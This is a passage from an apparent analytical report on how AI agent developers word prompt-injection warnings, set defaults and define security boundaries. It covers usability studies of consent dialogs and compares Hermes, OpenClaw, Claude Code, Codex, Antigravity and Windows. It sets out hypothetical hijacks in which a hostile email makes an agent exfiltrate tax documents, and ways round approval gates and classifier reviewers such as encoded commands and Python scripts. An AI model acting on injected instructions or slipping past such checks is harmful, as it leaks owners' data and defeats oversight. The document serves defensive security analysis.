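*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports the largest relevant experiment, which showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a typical consent dialog in twelve versions (a 2 × 2 × 3 design). Polite requests made people less likely to consent, and so did button texts that presented the decision as voluntary. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work in social psychology had found that politeness helps. They explain that people have learned to click through end-user license agreements (EULAs), and are more likely to accept a dialog blindly the more it resembles one. On this account, a polite, voluntary request interrupts the habit because it looks less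 like a EULA. To separate considered answers from automatic ones, the researchers looked at how long people took and whether they consulted the online help.

Sauro's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* quotes a passage reporting that more than half of the users took less than eight seconds. In Sauro's own data, about 2,500 people installing consumer software spent a median of six seconds on the license screen. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 32 words in eight seconds. That would get them partway into the sentence about a bad prompt in OpenClaw's early warning, but not as far as that sentence in the March version.

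OpenClaw's warning is much shorter and far more readable than a EULA, so owners may well spend more time on it. But it has the same familiar form, a block of text followed by a statement to accept. As with a EULA, owners who refuse can't use the software, which Sauro considers a good reason not to read the text.

An experiment with a fake installation screen shows more directly that people can accept a prompt without taking in what it says. For *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid people to review online games and sent them to a site that seemed to need a Microsoft plugin. Some saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher, while others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". With an ordinary dialog, 63 percent installed the genuine-looking plugin and 61 percent installed the suspicious one. Of the 53 people who installed the suspicious version, 44 couldn't pick out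 the publisher's name from a list afterwards.

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to OpenClaw's July question. In it, 81 people saw a dialog for granting access to all files and folders on the computer. Of the 41 who granted it, 34 couldn't identify what they had just allowed.

The researchers also tried making people use the important information before they could continue. When participants had to retype the publisher's name, 32 percent installed the suspicious plugin, compared with 60 percent for the genuine-looking one. Only 8 of 96 installed the suspicious plugin without being able to identify its publisher. Retyping also cut approvals of the file-access request to 2 of 28, but approvals of a harmless request fell by more than half, so some people had probably just been put off. Still, an owner who had to type "an email can make this agent send my files" would at least have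 seen that risk stated.

Changing the look of a warning seems to have less effect. In *On the impact of warning interfaces for enabling the detection of Potentially Unwanted Applications*, Stavova, Matyas and Just (2016) tested 15 versions of a question about whether a trial antivirus program should detect software such as adware, during about 26,000 installations. Warning images, a red "Notice", bullet points, an added example and links to more information made no significant difference. Listing the safer option first raised the share of users who chose it from 74.5 to 89.8 percent.

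Studies of website cookie dialogs also suggest that layout influences choices. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (2020), Machuletz and Böhme gave 150 students a consent dialog. Those who saw a highlighted "select all" button accepted more uses of their data, remembered their choice less well and regretted it more often. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study of 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, also found that preselected choices raised acceptance. When visitors had to opt in, fewer than 0.1 percent allowed every use of their data.

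OpenClaw's default of "no" favors the safer choice, so answering yes takes a little more intention than clicking a highlighted button. But website visitors could refuse cookies and keep reading, and the antivirus users got their program whichever option they chose, while OpenClaw's owners must answer yes to get a working agent. The default can prevent someone from accepting by absent-mindedly pressing Enter, but it doesn't ensure that those who answer yes have considered the warning.

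### The case for showing it anyway

The screen reaches people who would never look for a security page, and it appears before the agent can do any damage. It also has all four parts that researchers recommend for product warnings, though some are vague.

There is good evidence that a short notice can change what people install. In *Noticing Notice* (Good, Grossklags and colleagues, 2007), 222 people, nearly all aged 25 or under, decided whether to install three unbranded programs with unwelcome terms. Everyone could read the full license agreement, and some also got a short summary before installation. The summary cut installations of a file-sharing program from 85.9 to 30.8 percent, and of a weather program from 70.3 to 29.5 percent. Installations of a browser toolbar, the most popular of the three, fell only from 90.6 to 71.8 percent.

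OpenClaw is probably more like the toolbar, or an extreme case of it. People installing OpenClaw have sought it out, often after reading about what it can do, whereas these participants had no particular reason to want a nameless weather program, so a warning should turn away fewer OpenClaw users. Those it does turn away never run OpenClaw, so looking only at people who do would underestimate the warning's effect.

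In the same experiment, people who declined the weather program had spent an average of 59 seconds on the screen with the summary, while those who installed it had spent 3.4 seconds. When the researchers later showed the installers the summary again, only about 30 percent said they would still install the program. Most people who read the notice decided not to install, and its advice on settings went unread by most of the installers, who needed it.

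Good and colleagues also tried showing the summary just after installation, with a chance to uninstall. This reduced the number of people who ended up with the program about as much as the earlier notice did. Those who kept the weather program spent 14.5 seconds on the later notice, about four times as long as installers had spent on the earlier one, because they were no longer hurrying through the steps. OpenClaw's setup ends with a summary and a question about how to "hatch" the new agent. That would be a natural place for a second warning, though the moment when the owner connects a mailbox would be even better.

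## Hermes Agent's user guide and its vulnerability policy

Hermes Agent is an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research. Like OpenClaw, it can run commands on its owner's computer, and Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* lists more than twenty messaging platforms through which owners can talk to it. The company describes the agent's security in a user guide for people who run it and a vulnerability policy mainly for researchers reporting flaws. Since Nous Research rewrote the policy in spring 2026, the two documents have differed on which protections would still work if a hostile email took over the agent.

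### Eight layers and one boundary

Nous Research opens the guide, *Security*, by describing a "defense-in-depth security model", in which one layer of protection may catch what another misses. The company says the page covers "every security boundary" and gives command approval as its first example. The guide had five layers in March, seven in April, and eight by November, but the opening sentences stayed the same.

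Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, as it stood in July, states that "the only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." An adversarial LLM is a model that works against its owner, for instance because it has followed instructions in an email. A security boundary is a limit that the developers commit to maintaining, so any way across it is a bug. Nous Research calls the approval gate and similar screens "heuristics", meaning rules that catch many bad cases but offer no guarantee.

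| Layer in the guide | What it does | Status under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| User authorization | Decides who can talk to the agent | Required; a way around it is a vulnerability |
| Dangerous command approval | Checks commands that match risky patterns | Heuristic |
| File write safety | Keeps the file tools away from sensitive paths | Adds nothing where the shell can reach the same path |
| Container isolation | Runs shell commands in a container or cloud sandbox | A boundary, but only for shell and file operations |
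| MCP credential filtering | Withholds keys from connected tool servers | Reduces casual leaks; "not containment" |
| Context file scanning | Looks for prompt injection in project files | Heuristic |
| Cross-session isolation | Separates the data of different conversations | Everyone on the list of permitted senders has equal trust |
| Input sanitization | Checks folder names passed to the shell tool | Not containment, like everything inside the agent's own process |

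The operating system controls which files a program can open, regardless of what text the model has read. A screen inside Hermes examines the model's output, which an attacker can influence. The approval gate compares shell commands with a list of dangerous patterns, but the shell is a full programming language, so the same command can be written in endless ways. Nawi, in *Running Hermes Agent in the Cloud Safely*, suggests that owners test the gate with a plain deletion command and then with an encoded version that the shell decodes just before running it. Nawi expects the gate to miss some disguised versions. The post promotes a rival gate that analyzes commands more thoroughly, but Nawi presents even that one as an addition to operating-system isolation.

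The approval gate has also changed. In an earlier guide, which Gormes reproduced, Hermes prompted the owner about every flagged command by default. By November the default was "smart" mode, in which a second language model approves flagged commands it rates low-risk, rejects those it rates dangerous and leaves uncertain cases to the owner. The guide's overview still describes this layer as "human-in-the-loop", although a model now makes some decisions, and an attacker may have influenced the commands it evaluates.

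The usual distinction is between prompt-based defenses and enforced controls. Nous Research is stricter in its policy and doesn't accept even a list of permitted tools as containment. An agent without a mail tool could still send the documents through the shell or a Python script.

### How the two documents came apart

In April, the user guide and the vulnerability policy agreed. In that version of the *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, Nous Research called the approval system "a core security boundary" and counted a prompt injection that bypassed it as a vulnerability. The policy had changed by May 31, when Open Agent AI Security (2026) cited the new text in an analysis of the Hermes desktop app. One installation included both the July policy and a copy of the guide that still had the old opening, so at least one owner received both statements together.

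The rewrite made the policy franker, but it also narrowed what Nous Research commits to treating as a security flaw. In April, if an email got Hermes to run a dangerous command without the required approval, the company would have handled the report privately as a vulnerability. Under the new policy, it treats the same report as an ordinary suggestion for improving the approval gate.

### The same email under three setups

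Suppose the owner of the tax documents runs Hermes and asks it in the terminal to summarize the mail.

By default, Hermes runs shell commands directly on the computer, with the owner's access to files. The hijacked model searches for the tax documents and uploads them to a web address. Based on the patterns in the guide, neither command would trigger an approval request. The patterns include recursive deletion, changes to system files and scripts piped into the shell. They also cover uploads that contain a credential file or a variable whose name suggests a secret, but a tax return is neither. The scan for prompt injection doesn't help either, because it checks files that give the agent standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md, and not emails.

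A more careful owner has set Hermes to run shell commands in Docker, so the shell and file tools work inside a container that has no access to the documents. Nous Research recommends this setup for production use in the guide and writes that it "eliminates the need for dangerous command approval entirely". But the company warns in the policy that the setup doesn't confine plugins, connected tool servers or the code-execution tool, which starts Python scripts outside the container. According to the guide, these scripts can handle files without an approval prompt when the owner has typed the request in a local session. If both descriptions apply to the same version, a hijacked model could reach the documents by writing a script instead of a shell command.

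The third setup puts the whole program in a sandbox. Owners can use Hermes's own Docker image or NVIDIA's OpenShell, which can also restrict the network addresses the agent contacts. The agent then can't reach the documents unless the owner has shared the folder that holds them with the sandbox. It still needs the mailbox, so the emails remain at risk.

Nous Research supports only the third setup for an agent that reads inbound email or the open web. The company writes that owners who run the default with such content "are operating outside the supported security posture". This includes even someone who installs Hermes, changes nothing and asks it to read a web page.

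The guide has no equivalent sentence. In its comparison of setups, Nous Research lists the default's isolation as "None" and describes the default as best for "Development, trusted users". Most hobbyists would reasonably count themselves as trusted users. The deployment checklist recommends the second setup, which runs shell commands in a container.

Further down the same long page, the company is more candid about individual layers. It says the file-write protection is "not a hard boundary" and won't contain a hostile or compromised agent. It also warns that the owner's own list of forbidden commands doesn't replace operating-system permissions and an isolated setup. An owner who reads all of this could work out that most of the layers are weaker than the opening suggests, but still wouldn't learn that an agent that reads email needs a sandbox around the whole program.

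### Advice for a personal computer

Nous Research also has a page, *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine*, for people about to run an agent on "the machine you live on", as most hobbyists do. Its short answer is that "the defaults already do most of the work", and the company describes Hermes as "secure-by-default".

This description is fair when the model makes an honest mistake. Hermes checks before running a recursive deletion, and if it asks the owner and gets no answer within five minutes, it refuses the command. It also refuses a few catastrophic commands, such as wiping a disk, even when the owner has turned approvals off. Open Agent AI Security likewise found working controls behind the policy, including an approval override that injected text can't switch on. These protections help an owner a lot when the agent misunderstands a request.

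The command rules do far less against a hostile email. Nous Research explains this only near the end of the page, where it tells readers to "be clear-eyed" and says the rules are for an agent that is honest but wrong. For containment, it recommends running shell commands in an isolated environment, and its "cautious starting config" does this with Docker. An owner who copied that configuration and then connected a mailbox would be safer than with the defaults, but would still have the second setup when the policy calls for the third.

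The page also never explains how an agent might become hostile. It mentions prompt injection directly only once, in a list of further protections, as something Hermes scans for in certain files. A beginner could read the whole page without learning that the agent can end up following instructions in a stranger's email.

### What "out of scope" means

In its policy, Nous Research defines "out of scope" as "not a security vulnerability under this policy" and adds that the phrase does not mean "not worth reporting". Researchers report vulnerabilities through a private channel, with up to 90 days before disclosure. They report anything out of scope in the public list of issues, where the maintainers may still act on it but won't issue a security advisory.

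The vulnerability policy excludes prompt injection "per se" and anything that the owner's chosen setup permits. If an email makes Hermes upload the owner's tax documents under the default settings, that doesn't count as a vulnerability, because those settings let the shell reach the files. It would count if the email got Hermes out of a sandbox around the whole program, or if a stranger got past the list of permitted senders.

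OpenClaw's developers make a similar distinction. In February, OpenClaw's policy excluded "Prompt injection attacks" without qualification. A later version, OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, excludes them only when they bypass no other control, such as a login, a tool restriction or a sandbox.

The narrower wording still allows for flaws that developers can fix. Rapid7 lists a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.20 that let a prompt-injected model change settings reserved for the owner, including the sandbox policy. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a guard that failed because the developers kept its list of protected settings by hand, and the list was missing sensitive settings that the software had gained.

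Under both policies, fewer successful attacks count as vulnerabilities when an owner has switched on fewer controls, because there is less to bypass. OpenClaw's developers, for example, count command approvals as a security boundary, but OpenClaw never prompts for approval under its default settings. The same injected command could therefore reveal a vulnerability on a carefully configured computer but be expected behavior on a new installation.

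For owners, the list of "out of scope" items is a list of the remaining risks, since it covers harm that can happen while the software works as designed. An owner may misread the term as meaning that the danger is small, or that somebody else, perhaps the model's developer, is taking care of it.

Public vulnerability databases don't follow the projects' definitions, so an owner who looks up Hermes in one may find vulnerabilities that its developers wouldn't recognize as such. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026) records a flaw in Skills Guard, which scans add-ons for Hermes, and notes that the vendor did not respond to the report. CraftedSignal lists another flaw, in the function that detects dangerous commands. The new policy treats both components as heuristics and doesn't count bypassing them as a vulnerability.

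The guide's wording also matters to researchers, because under the policy Nous Research accepts reports of code that contradicts its documentation or "reasonable operator expectations". Someone who bypassed the approval gate could point out that the guide presents command approval as a security boundary. The report would probably be rejected, because the policy explicitly excludes such bypasses, but an owner who had read only the guide would also expect command approval to be a security boundary.

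### A report that no patch can close

A vulnerability report normally leads to a fixed version for users to install. A report that an email fooled the model can't, because a filter that blocks that email may miss a reworded one. If every successful attack of this kind counted as a vulnerability, the list of open vulnerabilities would never empty, and owners would keep installing updates that left them exposed to the next attack.

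The maintainers also have limited time. OpenClaw's developers cite the volume of "AI-generated scanner findings" as a reason to demand evidence of real impact, and they describe the project as "a labor of love" with no budget for paid reports. Hermes has no reward program either. The maintainers would learn little from another demonstration that injection works, and reviewing it would leave less time for flaws they can repair, such as the one in OpenClaw's settings guard.

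This is a good reason to exclude prompt injection from a vulnerability policy, but it doesn't explain why the plainest warning is in the policy and not in the guide. Nous Research wants operators to use the policy, in which it asks "reporters and operators" to think about the layers in the same terms. Yet the policy isn't among the four documents the company recommends at the end of its page on personal computers. OpenClaw's developers do better because they put both the exclusion and the advice to assume a manipulated model on a page of the manual, *Security trust model*.

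Some owners will hear about the policies from other people. Nawi wrote the post on Hermes as an "operator-friendly companion" to the policy and praises the policy as unusually clear. VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools* reported OpenClaw's position in March. But a hobbyist who installs an agent over a weekend may not follow such coverage.

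Developers can also use documentation to justify a weak default. In the April policy, Nous Research described running commands directly on the owner's computer as "the documented default, not a vulnerability". That is a fair answer to a researcher, who should read the policy before sending a report, but it doesn't help an owner who has never opened the policy. Nous Research could fix much of this by moving its sentence about the operating system to the top of the guide and telling owners there which setup they need for email.

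### Who is answerable

If Hermes sends the tax documents to a stranger, the owner will probably bear the loss. Nous Research publishes Hermes under the MIT license, a short standard open-source license under which the software comes "as is", with no warranty, and the authors accept no liability for damage. National law can limit such disclaimers, but the license itself gives the owner no claim. It also contains nothing specific to agents, so an owner who accepts it learns nothing from it about prompt injection.

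The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require more of some developers. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include software. According to Digital Watch's *EU Commission's new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*, the act entered into force on December 10, 2024, reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and the main obligations apply from December 11, 2027.

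One of those later obligations is to inform users. The European Union's *Annex II Information and Instructions to the User* (2024) lists the minimum information that must accompany a product, including instructions for secure use and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. An email that hijacks an agent seems to be such a circumstance. *Provide instructions and information to users (Annex II)* adds that the language must be easy for users to understand. Annex II lists the location of the vulnerability policy as a separate item, so a manufacturer that put its only clear warning in that policy would probably not meet the duty to inform users.

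It is less certain that the duty will apply to Hermes or OpenClaw, because the act generally excludes non-commercial open-source software. The European Commission says that offering free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if its manufacturer doesn't make money from it. The Commission published further guidance on July 27, 2026. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, commercial activity under this guidance includes selling the software, offering a paid edition and using the software to make money from services. Thomas Murray (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the act's meaning.

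Hermes is free, but it works with Nous Research's model access service, Nous Portal, as well as with competing services. If Nous Research makes money from owners who use Nous Portal through Hermes, a regulator could treat Hermes as part of a commercial activity. A purely volunteer project would have a stronger case for staying outside the act.

The act also has a category between these two, the open-source steward, for organizations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. The law firm BCLP describes stewards' duties as lighter. The first is to document a cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities. The duty to inform users under Annex II falls on manufacturers, so a steward could publish a policy as frank as Hermes's and leave a more reassuring user guide unchanged.

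## How Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft word the risk

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft employ security teams and make money from their software, so they have less excuse for a vague warning than a volunteer project. Like volunteer projects' agents, theirs run on hobbyists' computers, where mail and tax documents are stored.

### One sentence for a changing product

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a terminal or a code editor. It can change files, run shell commands and fetch web pages, and owners can connect it to outside services. On its security page, Anthropic defines prompt injection, lists safeguards against it and gives advice, such as running scripts in a virtual machine. Anthropic concludes, "While these protections significantly reduce risk, no system is completely immune to all attacks," and tells readers to "always maintain good security practices"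 with any AI tool.

That was the wording in November 2026. Anthropic had used exactly the same words in October 2025, when Claude Code worked quite differently.

| | October 2025 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a session starts | Read-only, asking before edits and commands | Depends on the plan and settings | In auto mode, for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions |
| Who reviews a risky command | The owner | The owner in Manual mode, a second model in auto mode | A second model, unless the owner switches to Manual mode |
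| `curl` and `wget`, which fetch web content | Blocked by default | Manual mode asks first | Manual mode asks first |
| Limit on writing outside the project folder | "a clear security boundary" | Needs the owner's permission in Manual mode | "a permission prompt", which an approved shell command can get around |
| Closing sentence | "significantly reduce risk" | The same | The same |

The phrase "these protections" therefore no longer means what it did in 2025, when it mostly meant that the owner saw each command before it ran. In the November version, five of the safeguards listed against prompt injection work as described only "in Manual mode", and Manual is no longer the usual starting mode. An owner who reads that sensitive operations require explicit approval has to notice that this applies "in Manual mode" and know which mode the session is in.

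Anthropic's statement about responsibility has also become less clear. In October 2025 and again in August 2026, it told owners, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." This is clear when the software shows the owner every command, but in auto mode most commands run without the owner's approval. A hobbyist could reasonably conclude either that the statement doesn't apply to those commands or that they are responsible for commands they were never shown.

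Some details on the page became franker over the same period. In the 2025 version, Anthropic promised that Claude Code's writing was "strictly confined to the project scope". By November, it explained that the limit works only by asking the owner for permission, and that a shell command, once approved, can write anywhere the owner's account can. It also warned that a rule forbidding a command matches the command only as written, and referred readers to the sandbox for firmer network limits. An owner who reads the whole list learns more than before about which protections are enforced.

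The closing sentence gives that owner very little information. It rules out only perfect protection, so it would be true whether one attack in a million succeeded or half of them did. It also applies to every computer system ever built. No future version of Claude Code could make it false, and that may be why it has lasted so long.

### A second model in the owner's place

Most of a new owner's protection now depends on auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as it stood in September 2026, describes how the software handles each action. It first applies any rules the owner has written to allow, forbid or ask about particular actions. It lets the agent read files and edit the project folder, with a few exceptions. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that approves or blocks the action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total,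 the software goes back to asking the owner.

The classifier receives the owner's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but the software removes any text returned by the agent's tools. A hostile email can therefore influence the agent but can't reach the classifier directly, and the classifier still checks the agent's next proposed action.

Suppose the owner has connected a mailbox to Claude Code and asks for a summary of the unread mail, and the agent is hijacked. It looks for the owner's tax documents outside the project folder. The first time its file tools read anything outside that folder, the software prompts the owner to decide whether to keep allowing it, but an owner who agreed weeks ago won't be prompted again. The agent then tries to upload the documents with a shell command. The classifier receives the request to summarize mail and a command that sends a tax return to an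 unknown address. Anthropic lists sending sensitive data to outside addresses among the things the classifier blocks by default, so the attack would probably fail.

Auto mode is much better than the default settings of OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, but it isn't an enforced control in the way a sandbox is. The software follows the classifier's verdict, but the classifier is a model that can be wrong.

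Anthropic states in a box marked "Warning" that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety." It tells owners to use auto mode where they trust "the general direction" of a task. The box doesn't mention prompt injection, possible consequences or an error rate.

Anthropic's advice was stricter when auto mode was new. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the launch announcement, described the feature as a research preview that reduces risk compared with skipping all permission checks "but doesn't eliminate it entirely", and recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic dates the launch March 24 and general availability July 10. By September, auto mode was the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and a table of common setups listed the isolation it needs as "None", with a sandbox or container optional.

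Anthropic may have been partly justified in relaxing its advice. The September page lists dozens of actions that successive versions had begun to block, including several ways of leaking files through a code repository. But neither text gives a measurement that explains why Anthropic stopped advising isolation.

In March, Anthropic compared auto mode with running no checks at all, and it is plainly safer than that. But as a default, auto mode replaces a setup in which the owner approved each command. Whether it is safer than manual approval depends on how carefully people answer approval requests, and Anthropic gives "reducing prompt fatigue" as a reason to use auto mode.

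Owners can end up in auto mode without doing much. The first session after installation may start in Manual mode and later ones in auto. The terminal shows a notice about the change once, at the top of the session. In Manual mode, the prompt to approve a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so one keystroke can approve the command and prevent most later prompts.

One passage on the page is a model of how to describe residual risk, because it tells the owner in three sentences what can fail, why, and what to do about it. An owner can tell the agent in conversation not to do something, and the classifier will block actions that break the instruction. Anthropic warns that this protection can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message, and advises owners who want "a hard guarantee" to write a rule that forbids the action. Summer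 Yue said her OpenClaw agent lost an instruction in this way.

### Measurements in another document

Anthropic's separate guide to deploying Claude Code securely, which is mainly for developers and companies, explains the mechanism better than the security page does. Anthropic writes that the flexibility that makes such agents useful also lets the content they process influence their behavior. Its example is a README with "unusual instructions", which Claude Code might follow "in ways the operator didn't anticipate". This is mild wording for an attack, but the example is concrete enough for a beginner to picture.

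The guide refers readers who want numbers to the system card (the report a company publishes about a model's capabilities and safety tests) for the model they deploy. This suits a company choosing one model for a product, but a hobbyist would have to find out which model the session is using, locate its card and work out what the percentages measure. OpenClaw's use of a 0.5 percent rate showed that the last step is hard. Besides the model described in the card, the hobbyist's risk depends on the classifier, the settings and the accounts connected to the agent.

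Anthropic writes in the guide that Claude models are designed to resist injection, but that if a malicious file tells an agent to send customer data to an outside server, network controls "can block that request entirely". Hobbyists may think this example doesn't apply to them, because it is about customer data and the guide says earlier that a developer with a laptop "has different requirements" from a company that handles such data. The requirements do differ, but a personal laptop may hold a tax return, saved passwords and a browser logged in to the bank.

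Anthropic offers a free tool, `sandbox-runtime`, that confines an agent to listed files and internet domains without Docker. The company acknowledges that the agent can still misuse any domain on the list. For example, an agent that needs access to a mail service could be made to send mail through it.

### Warnings in the names of settings

Owners who don't want Claude Code to ask for permission can start it with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The name is itself a warning, which people see when they make the choice and can't scroll past as they could a paragraph on a security page. Anyone who copies the command from a tutorial also copies the word "dangerously". By contrast, a tutorial that includes OpenClaw's `--accept-risk` can remove the whole installation warning from view.

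The name of this Claude Code mode doesn't explain the danger, and "permissions" may sound merely administrative. In its documentation, Anthropic warns about the mode as bluntly as any open-source developer does, saying that it "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" and that owners should use it only in isolated environments without internet access. The first interactive session in this mode opens with a dialog in which the owner accepts responsibility for what the agent does unchecked. Claude Code stores the answer and doesn't show the dialog again. On Mac and Linux, it also won't run in this mode with administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox, a restriction that protects people who paid no attention to the name.

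The same mode has milder names elsewhere. It is `bypassPermissions` in a settings file and "Bypass permissions" in the menus. To make it available in VS Code, an owner has to turn on "Allow dangerously skip permissions", but the desktop app's switch is labeled "Allow bypass permissions mode". An owner using the desktop app can therefore take the same risk without seeing the word "dangerously".

The page also uses a confusing settings value for Manual mode, `default`, which dates from when sessions started in that mode. On most personal plans, sessions now start in a different mode, so an owner who wants Manual mode has to choose `default`. OpenClaw's `security="full"` is worse because it is the loosest setting, and a beginner could easily mistake it for the strongest protection.

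OpenAI's equivalent option for its coding agent Codex is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, the most informative of the names because it lists what the owner is giving up. But OpenAI also provides a short form, `--yolo`, from "you only live once", which has the same effect but replaces the warning with a joke. Since people prefer to type less, many will see only the short form. OpenAI advises owners to use a related setting, `danger-full-access`, "only when you want Codex to act with full access". That advice is circular, so it doesn't help owners decide when to use the setting.

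Google's names for similar settings in Antigravity, its agent-based code editor, suggest speed. In the forum post *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode*, a user reports choosing "Turbo" for terminal commands and "Always Proceed" for reviews. Neither name suggests that the owner is giving anything up. The user was annoyed that the software still asked for confirmation, and had already installed an extension meant to accept the requests automatically. A frightening name would probably not have made much difference to someone that determined.

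### Codex and the network switch

In the May 2026 version of *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's security page for Codex, the central warning follows a long description of the network settings: "Use caution when enabling network access or web search in Codex." The next sentence explains that prompt injection can cause the agent "to fetch and follow untrusted instructions". It describes how the agent fails but not what the owner might lose.

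OpenAI's *Agent internet access* page, which covers the version of Codex that runs on the company's servers, lists malware and the theft of code or secrets among the dangers of going online. It asks users to allow only the domains they need and to review the agent's output and work log. The warning for people who run Codex on their own computers is vaguer, although there is more to steal there. Neither warning includes an estimate of how often these problems occur.

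"Use caution" is weak advice because it specifies no action. Codex's default settings protect the owner more. On a personal computer, Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The commands can write only to the project folder and temporary directories, and they have no network access. If an email hijacked the agent, a command to upload the tax documents would fail, or Codex would ask the owner for permission to go online.

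This protection has gaps. Connected apps, such as a mail service, don't run as shell commands. Codex always asks before using an app's tool that is labeled destructive, and it can ask about others labeled as having side effects, so the protection relies partly on labels the app supplies. The warning is about "enabling" web search, but search is on by default, so an owner who reads the warning and changes nothing has an agent that reads text written by strangers. The default search uses OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live ones. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injection, but that owners should still treat the results as untrusted.

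The `--yolo` option removes the sandbox and the approval requests, and it also switches web search to live pages. The option's long name leaves out the web search change.

### Antigravity's question about trust

Google has two sets of notices because it has replaced one product with another. In May 2026, Google's *Sandboxing in the Gemini CLI* told users of its command-line agent that "Sandboxing reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks," and asked them to choose the most restrictive profile that still allowed their work. The warning is about as vague as Anthropic's. Google's *Trusted Folders*, still online in August, describes a feature that asks the owner to approve a folder before the agent loads that folder's settings, which could otherwise run malicious code. The feature is off by default, so the owners who most need the approval prompt will probably never see it.

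By then Google had retired the Gemini CLI. *Using Google's New AI Command-Line Assistant* (Lin, 2026) gives June 18 as the retirement date and names a command-line version of Antigravity as the successor.

Google puts Antigravity's warning in the dialog where the owner decides whether to trust a project. As quoted by the security company Mindgard, Google warns that the product "may cause an AI agent to take unsafe actions based on the files' content" and that this can result in "data exfiltration or data loss". Google does not say how often this happens.

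Mindgard thinks Antigravity's dialog understates how much damage an attacker can do. It also points out that owners have to trust a project before they can use any of Antigravity's main features, whereas VS Code users can decline and still do most of their work. Antigravity's dialog therefore gives owners little real choice, and OpenClaw's installation screen has the same weakness.

TechTalks' *Prompt injection attack tricks Google's Antigravity into stealing your secrets* (2025) describes an attack that researchers demonstrated soon after Antigravity's launch. It advises owners to audit the default settings and to remove webhook.site, a service that records whatever anyone sends to it, from the sites the agent's browser may visit by default. TechTalks notes that Google warns users about data theft when they first set up the product, but argues that the attack shows disclaimers are no substitute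 for secure defaults.

Google has since added protections. According to a reply in the forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, a release of June 22, 2026 makes the agent ask before it opens certain sensitive folders, but only when strict mode is on.

### A switch in Windows

Microsoft has been testing features that let agents such as Copilot work with a person's files and programs in a separate Windows session. Its support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), last revised on December 5, 2025 and unchanged in June 2026, warns of cross-prompt injection, "where malicious content embedded in UI elements or documents can override agent instructions". The results could include "data exfiltration or malware installation". Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) had used the same wording in October 2025.

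This notice is more direct than the others about harm to an ordinary computer. It uses "can override" without a softening adverb and mentions malware, which most people know is bad. But a home user might need to look up "UI elements", "exfiltration" and the abbreviation XPIA. "A document can contain hidden orders that make the agent steal your files" would tell that user the same thing.

Microsoft now recommends that readers go through the page and "understand the security implications" of enabling an agent. An earlier version made that understanding a condition for turning the feature on. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes it as telling people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications".

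The Windows feature is off by default, and only an administrator of the computer can enable it. Once on, it applies to everyone who uses the computer, so on a family machine one person may read the notice and accept the risk for everyone else. Agents can then ask for access to six personal folders, including Documents, where many people would keep a tax return. In recent preview versions, Windows asks for consent, and the owner can choose to always allow access, be asked each time, or never allow it.

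Microsoft's caution in 2025 applied to a feature still in testing, which is easy to leave off by default. Claude Code's history suggests that defaults can loosen as a product matures, so Microsoft may not keep the feature off in the finished version.

Microsoft has meanwhile become plainer with developers. In June, its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presented containment as the way to keep unpredictable behavior from becoming "uncontrollable risk". In October, the company announced that its execution containers, which let Windows enforce limits on an agent's file and network access, were generally available. The announcement, which a Windows forum reposted as *Microsoft Execution Containers*, includes the line, "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Nous Research makes much the same point in Hermes Agent's vulnerability policy, which is also written for specialists.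 Hobbyists will benefit only if their agents' developers adopt the containers.

### Candor and defaults compared

| | Where the key phrase appears | Consequence named | Rate given | What it asks of the user | Default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | End of the prompt injection passage on the security page | None | No | Maintain good security practices | A classifier reviews most commands; the sandbox is off |
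| Codex | Security page, below the network settings | The agent follows untrusted instructions | No | Use caution | The sandbox is on; commands have no network access |
| Antigravity | Dialog about trusting a project | Stolen or lost data | No | Decide whether to trust the project | Main features wait for the owner's trust |
| Agent features in Windows | Support page | Stolen data, malware | No | Read the page and understand the implications | Off |

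Commercial notices can be as candid as open-source ones. The clearest example is from Cursor, a commercial code editor whose agent also has a classifier to review its actions. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces the documentation from June, which includes the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary". Below it, Cursor's developers explain that the classifier can make mistakes and may allow something the owner would have blocked. Hermes Agent's vulnerability policy is just as frank about that agent's screening, but Cursor's developers put their warning in the manual, where the people who run the agent are more likely to find it.

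OpenClaw's developers also do better than the four large companies by publishing attack rates in their documentation, though those rates have the problems described earlier. None of the four companies gives attack rates in these notices. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, but in a blog post about its browser agent rather than in these notices.

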